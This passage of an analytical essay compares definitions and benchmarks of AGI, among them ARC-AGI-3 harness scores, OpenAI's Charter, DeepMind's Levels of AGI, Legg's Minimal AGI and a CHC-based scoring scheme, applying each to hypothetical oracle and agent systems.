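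Whether an oracle can take the test therefore depends on how someone has set it up. By itself, it has no score, which is different from a score of zero. Once it is in a loop, its score is meaningful, because choosing an informative move also takes intelligence. A system could be excellent at inferring a rule from examples that someone else picked but hopeless at picking them. When the test launched, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% in this loop.

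### GPT-6 Astra and the scores since

The situation changed within six months, when GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning. In the standard harness, the model has to write down anything it will need later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Extra thinking does not explain the difference, because the model still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That is 34 points above the best standard result, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes.

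Astra also used fewer moves on 96% of levels than the median for people who completed the level. On average, it used 51.7% fewer moves per level. Both figures come from a run with the adapter at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%, not from the 99.9% run. ARC Prize had expected efficiency in moves to continue to distinguish people from machines, and says that with Astra it no longer does.

A run can be efficient in moves and still be expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while a human tester received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. Chollet's formula penalizes reliance on experience and priors, but not use of money or electricity, so the expense is not a defect by his definition.

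Newer models show the same gap between harnesses. The standard scores below for models after GPT-6 Astra come from Faisal.

| Model | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize lists Claude Fable 5.2's score of 97.7% without naming the harness. It is presumably an adapter score, since the model's score with the standard harness is much lower. Which model scores highest therefore depends on the harness.

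A harness can add strategy as well as memory, which changes what the score measures. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built after studying a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. The foundation concluded that scores with such harnesses reflect the designers' intelligence as much as the model's. It has since reported results with developers' general-purpose adapters, but labels them separately.

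ARC Prize warned from the start that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated the warning when Astra's score came close to perfect. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, which the real world often lacks. The AGI Society says that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

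### The four test cases

Chollet's formula gives a scale for intelligence but no threshold for AGI. ARC Prize sets one by defining AGI as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". All four test systems give expert answers in every subject, but this is little evidence that they meet the definition, because a system can owe its expertise to enormous training. Whether they qualify depends on how quickly each one would master a subject that nobody had written about.

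The restricted agent and the trained predictor could both do well at this. The restricted agent isn't allowed to act, so it can't run its own experiments, but it can still learn from what people teach it. The trained predictor can learn new skills too if it can learn from a handful of new examples. Otherwise, it is only a very large store of answers. Physical skills are a problem for both, because "any skill a human can" includes riding a bicycle, and an oracle could at most write software that rides one. Under Chollet's framework, this would probably count as acquiring the skill, but on a more literal reading of ARC Prize's sentence, no oracle can be an AGI.

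The predictor in a loop can take all three tests unmodified. If it learns new games as quickly as people do, it has the strongest case of the four for being generally intelligent, although the same model does the learning when a person relays the moves.

For simplicity, Chollet's framework assumes that a system starts every new task with a blank state, so forgetting harms the memoryless predictor mainly in the middle of a task. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle is given in full in a single question, and the memoryless predictor can solve it as well as the trained predictor can. In ARC-AGI-3, every move is a new question. The memoryless predictor would see a picture but have no record of what the last key press did, so it might repeat it.

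Even the standard harness carries over the model's notes, so none of the published scores above comes from a model with this little memory. The scores still suggest that memory matters a lot. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% to a harness that discarded its reasoning after each action. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) were keeping the reasoning and summarizing older material.

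Written notes could make up for much of the loss. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without training on the test games. If someone pasted a file like this into every question, the memoryless predictor could probably learn a game too, but the learner would then be the predictor and the file together.

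Without the notebook, the memoryless predictor fails Wang's definition, because nothing in one question can affect how it answers the next. It probably fails ARC Prize's as well, because it would have to relearn a skill each time it used it, whereas a person who has learned to drive can still drive next week.

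## Matching people at tasks and jobs

Several of the best-known definitions of AGI compare what a system can get done with what people get done, regardless of how the system acquired the ability. Chollet's formula, by contrast, lowers a system's score for the practice and built-in knowledge it needed. An employer choosing a bookkeeper has little reason to make that deduction, because good accounts are equally useful however the bookkeeper learned to keep them.

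### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. To pass Nilsson's test, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the proposal and its measure of progress, the fraction of those jobs that machines can do.

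According to *What is AGI?* (2013), an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nilsson later relaxed the requirement and decided that the capability to automate a job was enough, whether or not anyone had done so. One reason was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as buggy-whip making did. MIRI suggests listing the economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a US commercial driver's license. It admits that this is a bit unfair, since no single person could pass them all.

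An oracle would do well in some jobs and fail in others. Nilsson's lecture slides give examples that include financial examiner, computer programmer, receptionist and housekeeping cleaner. A financial examiner reads records and writes reports, and a programmer writes code, so an oracle with the right documents could do most of the work in either job. It couldn't do the cleaner's job, because it could only explain how to remove a carpet stain. The test also requires complete automation, and an oracle has not completely automated the receptionist's job if someone else still has to greet visitors.

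### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". A system that only answers questions would have the most trouble meeting the "highly autonomous" requirement.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. A system at the bottom of the paper's scale depends entirely on someone else for its ability to act and can act only as that person dictates. A system that only answers questions is close to the bottom. It has a little freedom because it chooses the content of its answers, but it does nothing until it is asked a question and stops once it has answered.

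"Autonomous" has at least two meanings here. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) distinguishes how long a task a system can finish once told to work alone from how much it starts without being told. The Charter's definition probably requires only the first, since most employees work on what someone has assigned them. That slightly strengthens the oracle's case, because an oracle asked for a mathematical proof might work for days without guidance. But its task ends when it answers, and it takes no further step until someone asks another question.

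The restricted agent is harder to classify. It can work independently for long periods, and only its operators' ban stops it from doing so. It is "highly autonomous" if the phrase describes what a system could do, as in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account, but not if it describes how the system runs. The Charter does not specify which meaning applies.

The definition requires a system to "outperform" people, not just equal them, but it doesn't specify which people. Aguilera Briones observes that phrases such as "better than the average human" leave the people, the tasks and the conditions of the comparison unspecified. "Most" is also ambiguous, because counting occupations, counting working hours and totaling wages could each give a different result.

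An oracle does much better on "economically valuable work". Businesses already pay lawyers, analysts and consultants largely for answers. Even in manual trades, part of the price is for knowing what to do. Suppose a repairer charges $120 for a visit, $90 for finding the fault and $30 for clearing the filter. An owner who clears the filter by following the oracle's instructions gets the same $120 of value, three quarters of it from the oracle. The oracle's rating therefore depends on whether the evaluator credits it with the whole repair or subtracts the owner's labor.

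Roofing, on the other hand, takes far more physical labor than advice. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant its definition to include physical work, because it shut its robotics research division in 2021. This is weak evidence, since OpenAI wrote the definition three years before the closure. They also object that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value. Such abilities could still count indirectly, for instance through the sale of books.

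An oracle could therefore do a large share of the world's valuable work, through people who act on its answers, and still fail the Charter's definition because it lacks autonomy. It is more likely to qualify under OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*, which describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a description that doesn't mention autonomy. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) makes autonomy one of three components of AGI, along with generality and intelligence, and suggests that many people implicitly have this combination in mind. An oracle could still have generality and intelligence.

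### Money, and the problem of adoption

A definition of AGI can also use profit, which is easier to measure than work. The Information reported in December 2024 that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, tied AGI to systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the companies announced new terms that required a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They changed the terms again in 2026.

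A profit threshold requires neither autonomy nor generality. A system that only answers questions could reach it with enough paying subscribers, and so could a narrow system. In the podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (Google DeepMind, 2025), Legg makes a similar criticism of a test in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million, saying that a trading algorithm might pass it and be able to do nothing else.

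An expert panel deals with a different weakness, the financial interest of whoever makes the declaration. Aguilera Briones argues that an author's financial interest in a definition doesn't make it false, but does make it less fit to be a public standard. Independent experts are less exposed to this criticism, but they would still need a definition to apply.

The main objection to measuring output is that output depends on adoption. Suppose two countries have identical copies of a system that drafts contracts better than any lawyer, but one country bans AI from legal work. The system replaces lawyers only in the country that allows it. If AGI means work actually done, the same system is closer to AGI in that country than in the other. Aguilera Briones finds that economic definitions cannot be used to classify a system until there is evidence that it has replaced labor.

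The usual reply is to measure what a system could do, whether or not it has been adopted, as Nilsson eventually did. Morris and colleagues do the same, because a capable system may go unused for legal, ethical or social reasons. However, potential has to be inferred from tests that somebody must choose, while anyone can look up wages and profits.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew up six principles for a better one:

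- It should concern capabilities, not processes, so a system need not be conscious or think as people do.
- It should cover both generality and performance. A chatbot that attempts everything but is often wrong has only generality.
- It should require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.
- It should concern potential, not deployment. Showing that a system can do the tasks is enough.
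- Its tests should resemble tasks that people value in real life, even if other tests are easier to score.
- It should describe stages on the way to AGI and beyond, not a single finishing line.

They then classified systems by performance and by generality. The examples below are their own approximate ratings from 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
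| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | Online piecework done by people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

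From the Competent level up, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A test of written English, for example, compares the system with people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system is rated at a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. The ChatGPT of 2023 was Competent at short essays and simple programming, but its overall rating was Emerging because it was worse at most other tasks. Morris and colleagues think that Competent AGI best matches what most earlier authors meant by AGI, and that the definition in OpenAI's Charter is closer to Virtuoso.

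The grid has only two columns, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized this division and proposed five grades of generality. Finer grades would suit oracles, which are far from narrow but cannot do everything a person at a desk can.

Autonomy has a separate scale, which rises from no AI to tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. A consultant does substantial work but only when a person asks, which fairly describes an oracle. More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy practical, but designers and users may choose a lower level. Morris and colleagues write that "we may develop an AGI, but choose not to deploy it autonomously", so in their view an AGI can work as a consultant.

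*The Autonomous Agency Scale* objects that these levels describe people's decisions about deployment, not a system's own capacity to direct itself. This is correct, and Morris and colleagues intended it, since they wanted to classify how people and AI work together. But as a result, their levels class both the restricted agent and the trained predictor as consultants, even though only the restricted agent has an ability to act that its operators could switch back on.

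### Classifying the four test cases

If expert-level answers put the four imaginary systems at the 90th percentile of skilled adults, any of them that counts as general is an Expert AGI.

Generality is more difficult, because some non-physical tasks don't end with an answer. Rebooking a repairer by email, for example, takes several steps with replies in between. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 non-physical tasks, of which 85 end with an answer and 15 need steps like these. The restricted agent could do all 100 in a trial where its operators lifted the ban, and the fourth principle requires only a demonstration. The predictor in a loop could also do all 100, if the examiners count the surrounding program as part of the system.

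The trained predictor could do 85 of the tasks by itself. Morris and colleagues decline to set a pass mark, though they expect it to be "a very high percentage" and probably below 100. The trained predictor would qualify as an AGI with a pass mark of 80 but not 90. The proportion of interactive tasks matters as much as the pass mark, and Morris and colleagues want a benchmark to include some.

Morris and colleagues also consider the ability to learn new skills essential, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. The trained predictor can keep what a user teaches it, provided it can learn from the lesson, but the memoryless predictor loses any new skill after answering. The framework does not specify how long a skill must last, though one lost after every answer would be of little use in most jobs.

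Without memory, a predictor also can't make effective use of help. It may produce a sensible request for the washing machine's model number, but when the owner sends the number, the predictor has no record of what it is for.

A system can perform worse in use than in tests. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from descriptions, as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the descriptions that produced its best work. Oracles are especially vulnerable to this problem. An owner who forgets to mention the water in the drum will get worse advice, because the oracle cannot go and look.

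### The median person and Minimal AGI

Genewein and colleagues equate their own standard, roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks, with Competent AGI. But Competent AGI is more demanding wherever a skill is rare, because it compares a system with the median person who has that skill. The median person cannot translate a contract from Portuguese at all, so a system that knew a few phrases would beat the median person but do far worse than the median translator.

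Genewein and colleagues use the performance of individual people today as their standard, because any human standard changes over time. People become more capable as their tools and education improve, and in theory they could pass any test by first building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

Legg, a coauthor of both papers, gives a third version in the podcast interview. He defines "Minimal AGI" as an "artificial agent" that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. He argues that a system meeting a lower standard would still fail at things we expect of almost anyone, and that a much higher standard would exclude many people, even though we regard them as generally intelligent. "Full AGI" would cover everything that human minds can achieve, including new theories in physics and great symphonies.

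Legg proposes testing for Minimal AGI in two stages. First, the system takes perhaps thousands of tests for which the examiners know typical human performance, and a single failure disqualifies it. Then a team spends a month or two looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. They may examine the system's internal workings. If they find no such task, Legg would accept the system as an AGI for most practical purposes. This standard requires less skill than the one in Levels of AGI, but it allows no gaps in the tasks the system can do.

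The word "agent" in the definition probably doesn't exclude oracles, because Legg gave nearly the same definition on the Dwarkesh Podcast with "a machine" in its place, and in his work with Hutter even a program that prints digits counts as an agent. An oracle is more likely to fail the second stage of the test. Almost anyone can remember to take a cake out of the oven after forty minutes and say when it is time. An oracle cannot speak until someone asks it something, so the team might quickly find a counterexample. One could reply that the oracle knows when the cake will be ready and lacks only a way to interrupt. The definition does not settle whether being unable to interrupt is a cognitive failure.

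The memoryless predictor more clearly falls short of matching people at jobs, because it can't learn over an extended period. Legg lists such learning among the things that the systems of 2025 did badly, and gives the example of a new employee, who has to learn the job over time.

| Case | OpenAI Charter | Levels of AGI | Minimal AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted agent | Only if "autonomous" describes a capacity | Expert AGI | Yes, if examiners may lift the ban |
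| Trained predictor | No | Depends on the pass mark and the share of interactive tasks | Depends on whether being unable to start anything is a cognitive failure |
| Memoryless predictor | No | Probably not, because it keeps no new skills | No |
| Predictor in a loop | Probably, if physical work doesn't count | Expert AGI, counting the program | Probably, counting the program |

Forecasts also depend on which of these definitions is used. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reported Legg's estimate, which puts full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. In the podcast interview, Legg guessed that minimal AGI was about two years away but said it could take one year or five.

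In a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. However, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) explains that the panel was predicting something much harder. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must outperform the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much as a person. Legg says in the interview that people who give very different dates for AGI often turn out to define it differently, and that he sometimes agrees with what they expect to happen.

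The limit on cost is unusual, and it can change whether a system passes. GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about nineteen times as much per game as a human tester could earn, so it would have failed a fivefold limit despite a nearly perfect score.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more tentative at the press briefing. Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". In another interview, which the AGI Society quotes, he went further and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

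Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Brockman had also given no definition, so nobody could check either claim.

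Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree* that the claims about Astra had serious flaws when judged by OpenAI's own definitions. This is a fair test, though the company may have been moving away from its old wording. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a new set of principles from April 2026 that puts less emphasis on AGI than the Charter did.

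On September 10, the AGI Society made a broader comparison of Astra's published results with many of the tests that researchers have proposed. For two of the oldest, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Astra had no direct test results for some other proposed aspects of general intelligence.

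Astra's available scores were uneven, and they did not show that it was better at answering questions, as an oracle does, than at acting, as an agent does. It got 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but only 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, which also consists of questions. In tests of acting, it got nearly 100% on the games of ARC-AGI-3 with a suitable harness, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

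None of these percentages shows by itself whether Astra outperforms people, which is what the Charter requires. A score of 41.4% might be far above or far below what a skilled office worker would get. Burnell and colleagues say that existing AGI benchmarks lack robust comparisons with human performance.

The AGI Society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had put it into formal, checkable form. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't indicate that Astra could have found it.

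### Who chooses the tasks

Marcus's response to Huang referred to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had proposed as a test. They range from following the plot of an unfamiliar film to making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Marcus and Brundage said that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. That objection is reasonable if the standard is a typical person, since hardly anyone could make such a discovery, but weaker if the standard is Legg's full AGI, which includes the greatest human achievements.

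The disagreement shows the other weakness of measuring output, which is that the verdict depends on the list of tasks and can depend on a single item. Morris and colleagues list five tasks that Marcus proposed in 2022: understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing a long program without bugs, translating proofs into symbols, and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. An oracle could attempt all of these except the cooking. Morris and colleagues doubt that passing all five would be enough for AGI.

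Their answer is a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks. They write that a system does not reach a level if it fails even one task that people can typically do, but elsewhere they expect the pass mark to be below 100%. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the failure has to be an important one. They seem to mean something like this, because they argue that a system could eventually do so well that any remaining failures would be too specialized or unusual to matter in practice.

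Legg's team of searchers applies the same idea more strictly. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected such a search to easily find tasks that Astra fails. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if there were no trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. An open search is harder to rig than a fixed list, because a developer cannot train a system in advance on tasks that nobody has thought of. The searchers must still decide which tasks are typical of people and which are cognitive.

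## Matching people faculty by faculty

Anyone who tests a machine on human tasks has to choose which tasks to include. Psychologists faced the same problem when they began testing people, and they developed a statistical method for finding out which abilities are separate. Two recent proposals for measuring AGI use psychologists' classifications of mental abilities, scoring a machine on each ability and comparing its scores with people's.

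### How psychologists divided up intelligence

The method is factor analysis, which starts from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold. Some tests correlate more strongly with each other than with the rest, which suggests that they draw on the same ability.

Suppose that scores on vocabulary and general knowledge correlate at 0.72, while scores on vocabulary and pattern puzzles correlate at only 0.40. A psychologist can use factor analysis to look for a few hidden variables, called factors, that would produce these and the other correlations in the table. One factor might influence both verbal tests and correlate at 0.9 with vocabulary and 0.8 with general knowledge, which gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A second factor might influence the puzzles and correlate with them at 0.8. If the two factors correlate at 0.56, vocabulary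 and puzzles should correlate at 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.8, or about 0.40. Because the factors are correlated, the psychologist can repeat the analysis on them to look for a more general factor that would account for their correlation.

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, came out of more than a century of such analyses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) describes the theory as having three levels. General intelligence, or *g*, is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and processing speed are in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a string of digits, are at the bottom.

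Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) from crystallized intelligence (knowledge and skill gained through learning). The two change differently with age. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier findings that processing speed peaks at about 18 or 19, short-term memory between 25 and 29, and crystallized intelligence between 60 and 70. Peaks forty years apart would be hard to explain if intelligence were a single ability.

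Most major IQ tests now follow CHC, though psychologists still argue about its details. CHC is based on factor analysis, which finds abilities by looking at how people differ, so it can't detect anything that everyone taking the tests has to the same degree. Practically every adult can start doing something without being asked a question, which an oracle can't do, so CHC is unlikely to list that as an ability.

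### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) bases its definition on CHC. More than thirty researchers wrote it, including Kevin McGrew, a leading CHC theorist, and the AI critic Gary Marcus. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

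The equal weights reflect uncertainty. In people, fluid reasoning predicts performance on other mental tests well, which might justify giving it more weight. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this may not be true of machines, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. They leave out physical skills and don't try to predict economic effects.

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
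|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve competition algebra problems | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Complete an unfamiliar visual pattern | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Reverse a list after adding a number | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story two days later | 0% | 0% |
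| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Name the larger of two numbers quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models were far above the human standard in some abilities and far below it in others. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for long-term memory storage. It also got none for avoiding false statements, which required an error rate below 5% on a set of short factual questions answered without a search engine.

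The "well-educated adult" standard is more demanding than it sounds. A system needs only to match the average educated person on the timed tests, but full marks for pattern puzzles require a score in the top tenth of the population, and full marks for mathematics require multivariable calculus. The system must also make short videos, which people can do only with tools. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone "highly proficient" in every area tested. Most graduates would probably score lower.

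These scores are old, and newer ones are hard to find. The definition's website, run by Hendrycks and colleagues, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. As late as September 2026, Jolakoski and colleagues used GPT-5's results to represent a frontier model. In *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the Center for AI Safety announced a dashboard that ranks newer models on other tests and, according to the center, tracks progress toward AGI.

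GPT-5's profile almost certainly understates what current models can do. One item GPT-5 failed involves working out an unstated rule from feedback, which Hendrycks and colleagues relate to ARC-AGI-3. Newer models score close to perfect on that test with an adapter. Those results are weaker evidence about long-term storage, because they depend on remembering earlier moves in a game rather than something from a session two days ago.

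*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) called GPT-5 roughly halfway to AGI and argued that most of the remaining work was ordinary research and engineering. In the essay, Adam Khoja, a coauthor of the definition, gave a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

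### What an answer-only system could score

The definition doesn't mention autonomy, so whether an oracle qualifies depends on the individual tests. If a predictor can see and hear, can reply in text, pictures or speech, and is quick enough to pass the timed tests, it can lose points only where a test requires something other than a reply or requires it to remember an earlier reply.

Memory accounts for the largest loss. All ten points for long-term storage depend on information that the system received in an earlier session. For example, the examiner introduces several fictional people and asks about their hobbies after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In other tests, the system has to follow a user's preferences a week later, repeat a phone number exactly, or redraw a diagram. The examiner starts a new session each time and turns off outside tools. The memoryless predictor must fail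 all of these tests because it keeps nothing from one question to the next, while the trained predictor could pass them all.

A system can earn one point by using a virtual mouse to draw circles or close browser tabs as fast as it can. A predictor that only answers questions can explain where to click but can't click. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the virtual mouse to the virtual keys with which a system writes its responses, so a lenient examiner might count mouse movements as output. But under the strict meaning of "oracle", the predictor doesn't earn the point.

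Learning from step-by-step feedback is also worth one point, which a system gets if it makes fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In this test, a person sorts cards that vary in color, shape and number. The examiner says only whether each choice was right, and changes the sorting rule from time to time without warning. Each card can be presented as a question and each choice given as an answer, so the test doesn't require a system that acts. The trained predictor can take it without difficulty. The memoryless predictor would lose each result before the next card, unless the examiner repeated all the earlier results with every question.

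| Test | Points | Trained predictor | Memoryless predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | Can pass | Fails |
| Moving a pointer | 1 | Fails | Fails |
| Sorting cards from feedback | 1 | Can pass | Fails, unless the examiner repeats earlier results |
| Everything else | 88 | Can pass | Can pass |
| **Highest possible score** | **100** | **99** | **88 or 89** |

The exact totals depend on the examiner. In one example of a reaction-time test, the system must respond whenever a blue flash appears in a video. A predictor that responds only after the video ends would fail and might lose another point. A system that forgets each remark could also do badly in conversation. But these adjustments are small. Of the 11 or 12 points that the memoryless predictor loses, all but the one for the pointer task are due to its lack of memory rather than its inability to act.

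The form of the answers also matters more than agency. The tests that require a drawing, a video, a rhythm or a spoken reply are worth about 11 points in total. An oracle limited to text would lose all of these points, even if its memory were perfect.

A system loses so little for lacking agency partly because the tests require only answers, even when the subject is action. For example, one planning question requires a valid itinerary for a 14-day trip to three cities, given the available flights and the dates of a meeting with a friend. The system doesn't have to buy the tickets.

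Hendrycks and colleagues define "self-sustaining AI" separately from AGI, as a system that can operate indefinitely without help, acquire resources and defend its existence. They say such a system could arrive before or after AGI, which is good evidence that they do not regard autonomy as part of general intelligence.

Taken literally, the definition still excludes the trained predictor, because AGI requires a score of 100% and the predictor can't move a mouse. That would be a strange reason to deny that it is generally intelligent. The trained predictor would easily meet the 95% threshold in Khoja's forecast, while the memoryless predictor would fall well short. The predictor in a loop could score 100% if the examiner counts the surrounding program. A restricted agent with memory could also score 100% if its operators let it use the mouse.

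### How to add up the abilities

The memoryless predictor's score of 88% makes it look close to qualifying, although it can't remember the question it has just answered. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% and zero for memory storage would suffer from a kind of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, but their formula lets a strong faculty make up for a missing one.

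Fourati argues that a measure of general intelligence should not allow this. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages known as generalized means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, each as a percentage of its maximum, and p controls how far high scores can make up for low ones. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At lower values of p, low scores reduce the result even more.

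GPT-5's ten scores, in the order of the table, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. They total 570, so their average is 57. Their product is 0 because one score is 0, so their geometric mean is also 0. If GPT-5 had passed one memory test worth a single point, its memory score would have risen from 0 to 10. The average would then have been 58, and the geometric mean about 49.

Fourati's own results are less extreme because he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. His 58% total for GPT-5 comes from an earlier version of the definition paper.

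| Way of adding up | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| Halfway to the geometric mean (p = 0.5) | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average of M(p) from p = −1 to p = 1 | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5's figure of 16 depends on the number substituted for its zero. With its current profile, substituting a millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15, and substituting a number a hundred times smaller gives about 10. Neither figure is very informative about GPT-5. Fourati prefers the last row, which combines lenient and strict ways of adding up. That figure depends less on the substitute, since GPT-5 would still get about 22 if its zero were kept.

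His main argument for strictness is that mental abilities depend on one another. Reasoning uses working memory, for instance, and learning requires lasting storage. He also cites the positive manifold, the tendency of people who are good at one thing to be good at others. This is weaker support, because a correlation between two abilities doesn't show that either needs the other. People with amnesia can still learn some skills through practice, so even memory is not a single part whose failure stops everything else.

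Fourati also argues that his preferred figure agrees with harder tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, closer to his figure of 24 than to 58. GPT-4 scored about 6% on a difficult set of reasoning problems, close to his figure of 7. These matches are probably coincidental. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles don't require long-term memory, the ability that lowers GPT-5's figure, and models have since passed 95% on that test.

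Another difficulty with a strict rule is that the result depends on how finely someone divides the mind. Fourati recalculated the scores within each of the ten abilities and found that several fell sharply. GPT-5's hearing score fell from about 60% to almost zero because it had failed some of the smaller tests, such as judging rhythm. The trained predictor scores 90% for speed because of the pointer and 100% for everything else, so its geometric mean is almost 99% across the ten abilities, but it would fall to zero across the individual tests.

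| System | Average | Geometric mean of the ten abilities | Geometric mean of the individual tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained predictor | 99 | 99 | 0 |
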